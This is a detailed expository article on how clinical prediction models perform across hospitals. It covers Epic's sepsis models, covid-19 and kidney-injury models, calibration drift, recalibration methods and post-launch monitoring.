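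A second study at Michigan examined how far the model relied on clinicians' own suspicions. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports the results for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers compared the scores of patients with and without sepsis. When they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, the patient with sepsis had the higher score in 87% of pairs. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so many of its correct warnings came when doctors no longer needed them.

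The first version of the Epic sepsis model did better in some other hospitals. Dutta and colleagues cite one study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, and another that found an AUC of 0.77 in an emergency department. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

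### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, after each had tuned it to local data (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection (a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics) together with a marked worsening in organ function. Since each hospital chooses its own threshold, they calculated the score that would have caught 60% of the septic patients at each site.

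| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the developer's figures. Version 2 also performed better than the first version at every site and threshold. On the same patients, the older model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

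The threshold, however, did not transfer between sites, even after local tuning. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have caught more cases but also flagged many more patients who never became septic. A hospital can't use a published threshold and expect the same mix of missed cases and false alarms.

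The table also leaves out some of the patients who were sickest on arrival. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A threshold that flags 60% of the remaining septic patients at Michigan flags only about 42% when the excluded patients are counted.

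Staff at all four sites could see the alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders count toward the definition of sepsis, the alert can help make the model's prediction come true. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which suggests the effect was small. But the earlier model had already been sending alerts at these hospitals, so the study did not compare version 2 with having no alerts.

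Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. They ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States and tested its scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of patients counted as septic ranged from 2,366 under the Medicare definition to 5,832 under Sepsis-3. A developer and a critic can therefore test the same model on the same patients and report AUCs that differ by 0.09 because they define sepsis differently.

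In their results, the AUC also depended on which patients were included. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, few of whom had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to monitor inpatients.

### Why counting per patient flatters a model

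Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical Michigan patient in the four-system study had 93 scores. Researchers can either reduce these to one score per patient or judge each prediction separately. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for 31,951 hospitalizations, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The hospitals silently ran Epic's general version of the model, without local training.

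| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Score used for a septic patient | Highest in the eight hours before sepsis | Highest in the past two hours, taken again every hour |
| Score used for other patients | Highest in the whole stay | Highest in the past two hours, taken again every hour |
| Outcome | Sepsis during the stay | Sepsis within the next eight hours |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 (average of the hourly AUCs) |
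| Positive predictive value at a score of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

An invented example shows how such a gap arises. Eleven patients arrive on the same day. Eight go home within hours and never score above 10. The other three, Frank, Grace and Henry, stay for a week, and only Frank becomes septic, on the fourth day. Frank's score is 30 on the first day, falls to 10, and reaches 35 six hours before his sepsis begins. Grace's score is 40 for most of the week and Henry's is 20.

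When the AUC is calculated per patient, Frank's score is 35, which is higher than Henry's and those of the eight patients who went home, but lower than Grace's. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.9. When it is calculated per prediction, Frank's score six hours before his sepsis is compared only with the scores of patients still in the hospital. He ranks above Henry and below Grace, so the AUC at that hour is 0.5. The eight easy comparisons are excluded because those patients had already gone home, and the staff on the ward that day did not have to make them.

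The two methods also count false alarms differently. With a threshold of 25, Frank's score of 30 on the first day sets off an alert, but no sepsis follows within eight hours. The hourly count includes this as a false alarm, but the per-patient count leaves it out because, for a septic patient, it covers only the last eight hours before onset. Researchers need to know when the sepsis began to choose those eight hours, and nobody on the ward could have known that at the time.

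The difference in length of stay adds to the effect. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm, and early false alarms for patients with sepsis did not count.

Tuttle and colleagues then tested the effect of muting alerts, which hospitals do to spare their staff. Each alert silenced further alerts for the same patient for eight hours, and the average AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later became septic often had an early false alarm, and the muting then hid the scores closer to onset. If Frank's sepsis had begun seven hours after his first-day alert, no second alert would have warned of it. The loss may be smaller in practice, since a nurse who has seen one alert may watch the patient more closely. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it substantially reduced the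 number of alerts, but they too found that it did not make the remaining alerts accurate.

Other studies have reported AUCs above 0.62 for version 2. Wong and colleagues also calculated results per prediction and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Both studies used locally trained models, and the Tufts method of averaging hourly AUCs may have lowered its result further. However, false alarms were similarly common in all of these studies. In the four-system study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who became septic within 12 hours.

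The right count depends on how the hospital uses the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, one result per patient is a reasonable summary, though a fair comparison must select scores the same way for patients with and without sepsis. If each high score interrupts a nurse, the hospital needs to know how often those interruptions are justified. Tuttle and colleagues also consider the prediction-level method incomplete, because its results change with the chosen time windows.

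The same problem arises with models for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, from May 2026, compared several neural networks on 157,323 admissions and simulated a new prediction every 12 hours. The network with the best AUC at a single point in time (0.961) required staff to assess between 18 and 564 patients for each true case, depending on the setting. Another network had a lower AUC (0.924) but required staff to assess about two patients for each true case.

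### Lost accuracy is not yet harm

All the sepsis studies above compare scores with later diagnoses. They can show that a model misses patients or raises false alarms, but not that anyone died or recovered because of it. The first version missed 1,709 septic patients at Michigan, but doctors could recognise sepsis without an alert, and many of these patients may have received antibiotics on time. A miss harms a patient only if staff wait for an alert or take its absence as reassurance. Comparing scores with diagnoses, for example by AUC, also doesn't measure the harm from false alarms. Dutta and colleagues warn of overtreatment, and staff may learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong.

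The little evidence on outcomes is more favorable. Dutta and colleagues found one study suggesting that patients did better with an alert based on the Epic model. After a hospital introduced the alert, the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower. They treat this result cautiously because the study identified patients by billing codes, and a hospital running a campaign against sepsis tends to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve. Wong and colleagues state that their study was not designed to measure effects on mortality.

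Hundreds of hospitals relied on the first Epic warning system, which often gave no useful warning. That is a good reason to replace it, but nobody has shown whether it harmed any patients.

### Models for covid-19

Early in the pandemic, researchers published prognostic models for covid-19 faster than anyone could test them. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 22 models from their published descriptions and applied them all to 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital in London between February and April 2020. Seventeen of the models were specific to covid-19, and the other five were general scores that hospitals already had. Of the patients, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, meaning that they either died or needed breathing support beyond ordinary oxygen.

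The AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. One of the two highest came from NEWS2, an early warning score that experts had developed by consensus and British hospitals used before the pandemic. Single measurements did almost as well. A patient's oxygen level on arrival predicted deterioration with an AUC of 0.76, and age predicted death with the same AUC. None of the 22 models had a consistently higher net benefit than these two measurements, even though Gupta and colleagues recalibrated every model to the London patients for that comparison.

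The test was less fair to some models than to others. Several developers had built models to predict "severe" covid-19, which they defined by fast breathing or low oxygen. Gupta and colleagues tested these models against their own definition of deterioration, which fewer patients meet, so the models appeared to overestimate risk partly because the outcome had changed. More than half of the patients had no measurement of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood marker that several models need, so the researchers had to estimate it from other data. The test also covered only one hospital.

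de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, covered far more ground. They tested eight models on about 47,000 patients in 18 countries, including the 411 from London, and used death as the only outcome, which leaves less room for argument about definitions. The table shows the four models that ranked patients best. The expected range is an estimate of the c-index that a new hospital or country might find.

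| Model | c-index in the development data | Pooled c-index | Expected range in a new setting | Observed/expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Wang clinical model | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Xie model | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Hu model | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.41 to 0.92 | 0.61 |

The models with the best original results declined the most. The Xie model's developers had reported an AUC of 0.98 in their own validation. The 4C score's original AUC was lower but changed little. Its developers had used patients from 260 British hospitals, whereas the other three models came from China, and the Hu model from a single hospital. *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19* also reported good results for the 4C score, with an AUC of 0.753 in one British hospital group's data, close to the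 0.767 in its developers' own validation.

The 4C score's predicted risks were less reliable in new settings than its ranking of patients. On average, 29% fewer patients died than it predicted, and in a new setting the number of deaths might be anywhere from a fifth of the number predicted to more than twice that number. The Xie model looks accurate in the last column only because its errors cancel out. Its calibration slope was 0.45, so its predictions were far too extreme. No model was well calibrated in every country, and de Jong and colleagues advise hospitals to recalibrate even the best ones before use.

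The patients in this test fell ill before May 2021, mostly before vaccination was widespread. Treatment has improved since, so a hospital that recalibrated the 4C score in 2020 could not assume that the score's predicted risks were still accurate in 2022.

### The kidney model built on veterans

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, presented a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind trained it on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, about 94% of them men. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a review from October 2026, gives the network's AUC as 0.92 and reports that the network predicted 56% of the episodes in hospital.

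Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether a model like DeepMind's also works for women. They did not have DeepMind's network, so they reconstructed parts of its design as 160 decision trees and trained them on veterans' data. According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, the study used 278,813 hospitalizations at 118 veterans' hospitals and 165,359 at Michigan, where the numbers of men and women were more even. The model performed worse for women at both the veterans' hospitals and Michigan.

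The researchers then added ten trees trained on Michigan patients. This improved the predictions overall at Michigan and narrowed the gap between the sexes there, but it widened the gap among the veterans. The difference between the two systems remained when the researchers compared women with similar characteristics, so differences in the women's illnesses don't seem to explain it. Cao suspects that veterans' hospitals care for men and women differently. The next section covers this and other possible causes.

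The study is good evidence that a model trained almost entirely on men can perform poorly for women, and that a fix made in one hospital system can worsen performance in another. It is weaker evidence about DeepMind's own network, which may have learned different patterns from the reconstruction. Like the sepsis studies, it measured predictions and did not track what happened to women whose kidney injury the model missed.

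### Kidney models that kept their accuracy

Other kidney models have performed well in new hospitals. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, took a model developed at one centre and tested it on about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals in three health systems. It ranked patients about as well in the outside hospitals as in the system where it was developed, and its alerts came nearly a day and a half before kidney injury. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* describes another model that reached an AUC of 0.884 on 16,760 patients in 145 intensive care units in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy, with more than 14 hours' warning.

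These results do not show that models usually succeed in new settings. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a kidney model across six independent US health systems and concluded that performance is likely to drop between sites. Published tests are also a poor basis for estimating how often models fail. Researchers have more reason to investigate a model that hundreds of hospitals use or that many people doubt, and developers have more reason to publish a test that went well.

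A model's setting can also change within the same hospital, because the patients change. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) tested one model through successive variants of covid-19. The AUC was 0.74 for patients from the Omicron period, with no significant drop from the original group, and the study concluded that the model had remained accurate. But its calibration index, where lower is better, rose from 0.02 in the original patients to 0.08 with Delta and 0.12 with Omicron. The change was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for Omicron ran from 0.04 to 0.47, so the error could be small or large. A hospital that used the predicted risks to decide on treatment would have needed data from more Omicron patients to know whether it could still rely on them.

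## Why does performance change between settings, and can it be repaired?

A model's AUC can fall at a new hospital even when every risk it predicts there is correct. Suppose two hospitals each treat 200 patients, of whom 60 die, and a model gives every patient the correct risk. At the first hospital, half the patients have a 10% risk of death and half have a 50% risk. At the second, half have a 25% risk and half have a 35% risk. The AUC is 0.74 at the first hospital and 0.56 at the second, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank. Recalibration cannot raise the second hospital's AUC, and only a new predictor that separates its patients could do so.

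*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on patients from clinical trials. The median c-index fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the trial data. Trials often admit similar patients, and adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so the mix of patients explains about a third of the drop. A hospital that finds a lower AUC than the developers reported should compare its patients with theirs before concluding that the model is at fault.

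A difference in baseline risk mainly affects calibration. Patients with the same age, diagnosis and blood pressure may survive more often at one hospital than at another because its care is better, or because its patients are healthier in ways the model doesn't include. If the difference affects everyone about equally, the patients' order by risk stays the same and the AUC hardly changes, but the observed/expected ratio moves away from 1. Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination, both between places and over time.

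### Different records and changing care

Hospitals also differ in how they record the same information. In a study of 2,407 women with an ovarian tumour, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals, the share recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. Those who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and the clinicians disagreed on what counted as hormone therapy. If a model was developed from thorough records, the weight it gives hormone therapy will not suit the patients of a clinician who rarely asks about it.

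Outcomes are also measured differently between settings. In 27 studies of models for delirium, a state of acute confusion, some researchers used a structured test, while others relied on ward nurses' observations or old charts, and some checked once a day while others checked more often. A hospital that checks for delirium more often will find more of it, so a model will seem to underestimate the risk there even if the patients are the same.

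A model's predictions can get worse when a hospital measures a predictor more precisely than the developers did. If the developers had only rough blood pressure readings, the errors made blood pressure seem less predictive than it is, so the model gave it a small weight. At a hospital with precise readings, that weight is too small, so the predicted risks are too close together and the calibration slope rises above 1.

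Care also changes over time. The EuroSCORE model predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the model predicted 7.6%. Patients had become older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which raised the predictions. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably lowered the death rate. The c-index stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a surgical department that tracked only the c-index would have missed that the model was now predicting almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

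A model's risk estimates can become less accurate over time, whichever method was used to fit it. Researchers built models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of US veterans admitted in 2003, using logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, among other methods. They then tested the models on admissions up to 2012, as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their ability to rank patients by risk changed little (their c-indices stayed near 0.75).

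These measures narrow down the cause of a problem but don't settle it. For example, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022), a review of 70 guidance papers, gives two common explanations for a calibration slope below 1. The developers may have fitted the model to chance patterns, or the predictors may have a weaker effect in the new setting. To tell which applies, researchers have to look at how the developers built the model and at the patients.

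### When a predictor records a clinician's suspicion

Some predictors, such as an antibiotic order, record what staff did rather than the patient's condition. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that models come to depend on such orders because fitting only minimises prediction error and does not distinguish a sign of illness from a sign that someone has noticed the illness.

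A model's performance can depend heavily on records of staff activity. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only these records and administrative data, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. Yang and colleagues also cite a test of the first Epic sepsis model. Its AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment. The second version lost little accuracy in a similar test, so researchers have to measure this dependence for each model.

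The usual check for data leakage does not find this problem, because leakage means using information that nobody had at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. An antibiotic order is already in the record when the model runs, so using it is legitimate, but the prediction may only reflect what the doctor already thinks. Deleting orders from the predictors is not enough, because a worried nurse measures blood pressure more often, and the extra readings also reflect clinical suspicion. The outcome may depend on that suspicion too, since some definitions of sepsis require a culture and antibiotics.

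Before a hospital uses a model, Yang and colleagues want developers to establish whether the information behind its performance is available when staff most need help, and whether anyone has tested the model under those conditions. To find out, researchers choose a sign that staff have recognised the problem, such as the first note of a suspected infection or the first relevant test order, and count only predictions made before it. Each sign has flaws, because doctors write notes late and some wards order blood tests routinely, so researchers repeat the analysis with other signs.

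Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this test has limits. A doctor may have been worried for hours before writing anything down. Cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients remain and how common the outcome is among them, so the drop in AUC does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians' actions. That reliance is a fault when a hospital buys the model as an early warning, but a model that estimates risk after the first tests can still help staff decide who needs intensive care.

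Clinicians' actions can also become less reliable predictors when a model is used at another hospital. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the test and 30 of them become septic, compared with 18 of the other 900. A model that uses only whether the test was ordered predicts a risk of 30% with a test and 2% without one, and its AUC is 0.78. A second hospital has similar patients but tests everyone on arrival. For 1,000 patients at this hospital, the model predicts 300 cases, but only 48 occur. It gives every patient the same risk, so its AUC is 0.50.

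In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) call such predictors "operational inputs" and doubt that a model that uses them should work everywhere. They would question how a hospital readmission model could perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much the patients, care and record-keeping differ.

### Can a model ever count as validated?

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients, measurements and periods differ. A successful external validation shows only that a model worked for one group of patients in one place and period. Even a model that had done well in tens of varied settings could fail in the next one. They reject two common criteria for success, a c-index above a fixed value such as 0.7 and a confidence interval that includes the developers' original result, because neither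 has a scientific basis. They also question whether journals should require an external validation in every article about a new model, since developers may respond by reporting the one setting where their model did well.

Taken literally, the claim applies to any forecast, because no number of past successes guarantees the next. It matters for prognostic models because their performance varies so much in practice. De Jong and colleagues tested several models across 18 countries, and for one of them, the Wang model for covid-19, a new hospital or country could expect anything from 0.23 to 1.89 times the predicted number of deaths. Van Calster and colleagues want more validation studies across many sites, followed by a local validation before a hospital uses the model, and by monitoring and updates afterwards.

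Youssef and colleagues propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model on current patients with the output hidden from staff, tunes it on the data from that period, and repeats the test at regular intervals while the model is in use. Software companies already manage their machine-learning systems this way.

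Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers often choose datasets for external validation because they are available, and that companies sell the same model to hospitals that no dataset represents. They question whether a hospital without its own data can rely on a test at a similar hospital, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and two hospitals with similar patients may still organise care differently. They add that local tuning can work with little data. In the first weeks of the covid-19 pandemic, researchers adapted a general model of patient deterioration to the new disease using a small number of cases.

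### Who can do the local testing?

Recurring local validation is hardest for small hospitals. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) states that many rural hospitals lack the patient volume, expertise and resources to adapt outside models or maintain them. About 30% of US acute care hospitals are critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds. A hospital that sees one relevant event a week needs about two years to collect 100. To estimate the calibration slope as precisely as Riley and colleagues recommended in their covid-19 example, it would need about 408 events, which would take nearly eight years to collect. A model could become inaccurate in about that time, as EuroSCORE's predictions became badly wrong in only slightly longer.

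The latest national figures come from an American Hospital Association survey run between April and September 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic records. Of the hospitals that used models, 82% had checked at least a few for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had checked at least a few for bias. Fewer had checked most or all of their models, and independent hospitals were far behind those in larger systems.

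| Checked for most or all models | All hospitals using models | Members of a hospital system | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 62% | 38% |

The figures for accuracy and bias had risen from 63% and 44% in 2023. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) calculates from the same 2024 survey that 47% of hospitals with models did all three checks for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of the three.

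These numbers probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. Only about half of the invited hospitals took part, the chief information officer usually answered, and nobody verified the answers. A hospital could count a test on data from elsewhere in its system. The questionnaire gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, so a hospital could truthfully report checking accuracy without having looked at calibration. The survey also covers models for billing and scheduling, so it is an imperfect guide to prognostic models.

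External studies spare hospitals some of this work. Gupta and colleagues found that 22 covid-19 models performed poorly, which was reason enough for a small hospital elsewhere not to test them itself. But external studies do not cover every model. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia*, a 2020 study of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, could test only 24 of 131 published models because of poor reporting and predictors missing from the available data.

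Youssef and colleagues show that a hospital cannot learn from an external study whether a model will work there, but they do not show that hospitals could do without such studies. A hospital with only its own data would have no practical way to begin choosing among hundreds of models. For rural hospitals, *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a 2025 review, suggests exploring partnerships, including data sharing, with academic medical centres. Pooling data helps with the shortage of patients, but the pooled result may again not describe any single hospital well.

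### Repairing a model

A hospital can often keep most of a badly calibrated model. Binuya and colleagues found a consensus that researchers should first try to adjust a reasonable existing model, because building a new one discards the information gained from earlier patients. The options range from changing a single number to building a new model, and more extensive changes need more local data.

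| Repair | What changes | Does the ranking change? | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| New baseline risk | One number for each horizon | No | Risks are too high or too low overall |
| New slope | One further number | No | Risks are also too extreme or too close together |
| Refitting | The weights of some or all predictors | Yes | Some predictors matter more or less than before |
| Rebuilding | The predictors as well as their weights | Yes | Important predictors are missing or have lost their meaning |

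Suppose a model predicts the risk of death within one year. Baseline survival was 0.80 at the hospital that developed the model but is 0.90 at the hospital that wants to use it. For a patient with twice the baseline hazard, the original model predicts a risk of 1 − 0.80², or 36%. With the correct baseline, the risk is 1 − 0.90², or 19%. If doctors offer a risky treatment to everyone above 25%, the uncorrected model would lead them to offer it to this patient, whose correct risk is below the threshold.

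The hospital can find the new baseline by dividing the number of deaths that occur during follow-up by the number the model predicts. If 100 deaths occur and the model predicts 212, the ratio is 0.47, and the new baseline survival is 0.80^0.47, or 0.90. This assumes that the weights still hold and that the hazard is lower by the same proportion throughout the year. With only 100 deaths, chance could move the ratio by about 20% in either direction. That would put the patient's risk between 16% and 23%, so the hospital can still be confident that 36% is too high.

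The next step is to multiply every patient's b·x by the calibration slope:

S(t|x) = S₀(t)^exp(slope × b·x)

Here S₀(t) is the new baseline survival. If the slope is 0.7 and the baseline survival stays at 0.90, the risk of the patient with twice the baseline hazard falls from 19% to 16%, and the risk of a patient with half the baseline hazard rises from 5% to 6%. Neither repair changes the order of the patients' risks, so neither can improve a poor c-index. For this reason, some methodologists in the review by Binuya and colleagues consider poor discrimination worse than poor calibration.

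Refitting a model can change how it ranks patients by risk, but it needs far more data than recalibration. A hospital that refits a model with 20 predictors has to estimate 20 weights instead of one or two numbers, and with few patients the model will fit chance patterns. Statisticians reduce this overfitting with shrinkage, which pulls the new weights towards more conservative values. They can also use a closed testing procedure to compare the possible repairs and select the most conservative one that significantly improves the fit.

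Rebuilding a model carries the greatest risk of overfitting, but it is sometimes necessary. For example, if a hospital tests every patient's lactate on arrival, whether the test was ordered no longer helps distinguish between patients, and changing that predictor's weight cannot fix this. The hospital could use the test result as the predictor instead, but that would be a different model.

Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating deep neural networks. A hospital could in principle recalibrate a network's output without access to its inner workings, because estimating a new baseline or slope requires only the predicted risks and the outcomes. The hospital would usually need the developer's help to refit the network itself.

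All these repairs rely on the local records being correct. If a hospital's records omit deaths at home, the model will appear to overestimate the risk of death, and recalibration will make its predictions too low. Staff should therefore find out why predictions and recorded outcomes differ before they change the model, then test the updated version on patients whose data they did not use for the update.

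### Monitoring after launch

Even a well-repaired model needs monitoring. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a 2026 review of AI for eye disease, recommends that hospitals monitor calibration, changes in devices and measurement procedures, shifts in the patient population, performance in subgroups, and how often clinicians override the model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, also a 2026 review, describes DEPLOYR, a tool that tracks AUC, calibration, net benefit and changes in the incoming data. DEPLOYR revealed differences between a model's performance on past records and in live use.

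How often a hospital should check a model depends on what it is checking. Each day, staff can compare incoming data with last month's, because this requires no outcomes. If a laboratory switches its creatinine results from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, the values rise about 88-fold, and a daily check would catch the change before many patients were affected. Staff can also count alerts every week. Checking calibration takes longer because the hospital has to wait for outcomes. It can assess a 48-hour prediction of kidney injury within days, but a one-year prediction of death only after a year. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the monitoring effort to the risk, so a model that triggers treatment deserves closer attention than one that predicts missed appointments.

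Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions, because a patient whom an alert saves looks like a false alarm.

Someone also has to be able to switch the model off. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals with models held a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating them, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three quarters named more than one group. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the models. This works because each group has its own task. The survey covered who was accountable for evaluation but not who could stop a model, so a hospital might have four accountable groups and nobody with the authority to turn off faulty alerts outside office hours. Staff also need to know what to do without the model, especially if it has replaced an older score or a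 routine check.

Updating a model frequently to correct for drift can make its predictions less reliable. Suppose a hospital expects 20 deaths each quarter, and its patients and care stay the same. The count will still vary by chance, falling between about 12 and 29 in most quarters. If the hospital resets the model's baseline risk every quarter to match the latest count, the same patient's predicted risk could more than double from one quarter to the next.

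Some methods reduce these swings by updating the model continuously and giving earlier patients gradually less weight. The hospital has to choose how quickly to reduce that weight, because a fast reduction makes the predictions follow random variation and a slow one makes them lag behind real changes in care. Each update also produces a new version that nobody has tested, and it can change how many patients cross a threshold that staff are used to. Binuya and colleagues found no framework for validating models that keep changing, and no method for removing predictors that are no longer clinically important.

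## Can an accurate prognosis lead to worse treatment?

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which produced rules that people could read, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

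The neural network had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they could not inspect it for similar errors, for example about pregnant women, who may also receive more intensive care. They chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC because they could simply change the weight it gave to asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Changing such a weight removes a known error, but the right weight cannot be learned from the records, because doctors almost always gave intensive care to pneumonia patients with asthma. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model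 as good for a health insurer but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which the model predicts correctly.

### Risk under past care

To choose a treatment, a doctor has to compare the patient's risk with the treatment to the risk without it. A standard prognostic model instead estimates the risk for similar patients under whatever mix of treatments their doctors chose. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call this the risk "under current care". They describe how developers deal with past treatment and why the usual approaches can mislead a doctor deciding whether to treat.

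Some developers include the treatment as a predictor. The PREDICT model, based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it estimates a risk of 11%. If her doctor changes the entry for medication to "no", the estimate drops to 8%. Doctors had probably prescribed the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and which the model does not include. Statisticians call this confounding, when something affects both who gets the treatment and how patients fare. Because of it, she should not conclude from the lower estimate that stopping the medication would protect her.

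A model can also include too many variables. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19 than otherwise similar non-smokers. This is likely because the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and so attributed part of the harm from smoking to the disease. The researchers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but French policymakers almost left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

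Other developers use data only from patients who had the treatment. One review covered 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 were intended to help doctors decide whether to start it. These models may predict accurately who will die on the machine, but their data include no patients who went without it.

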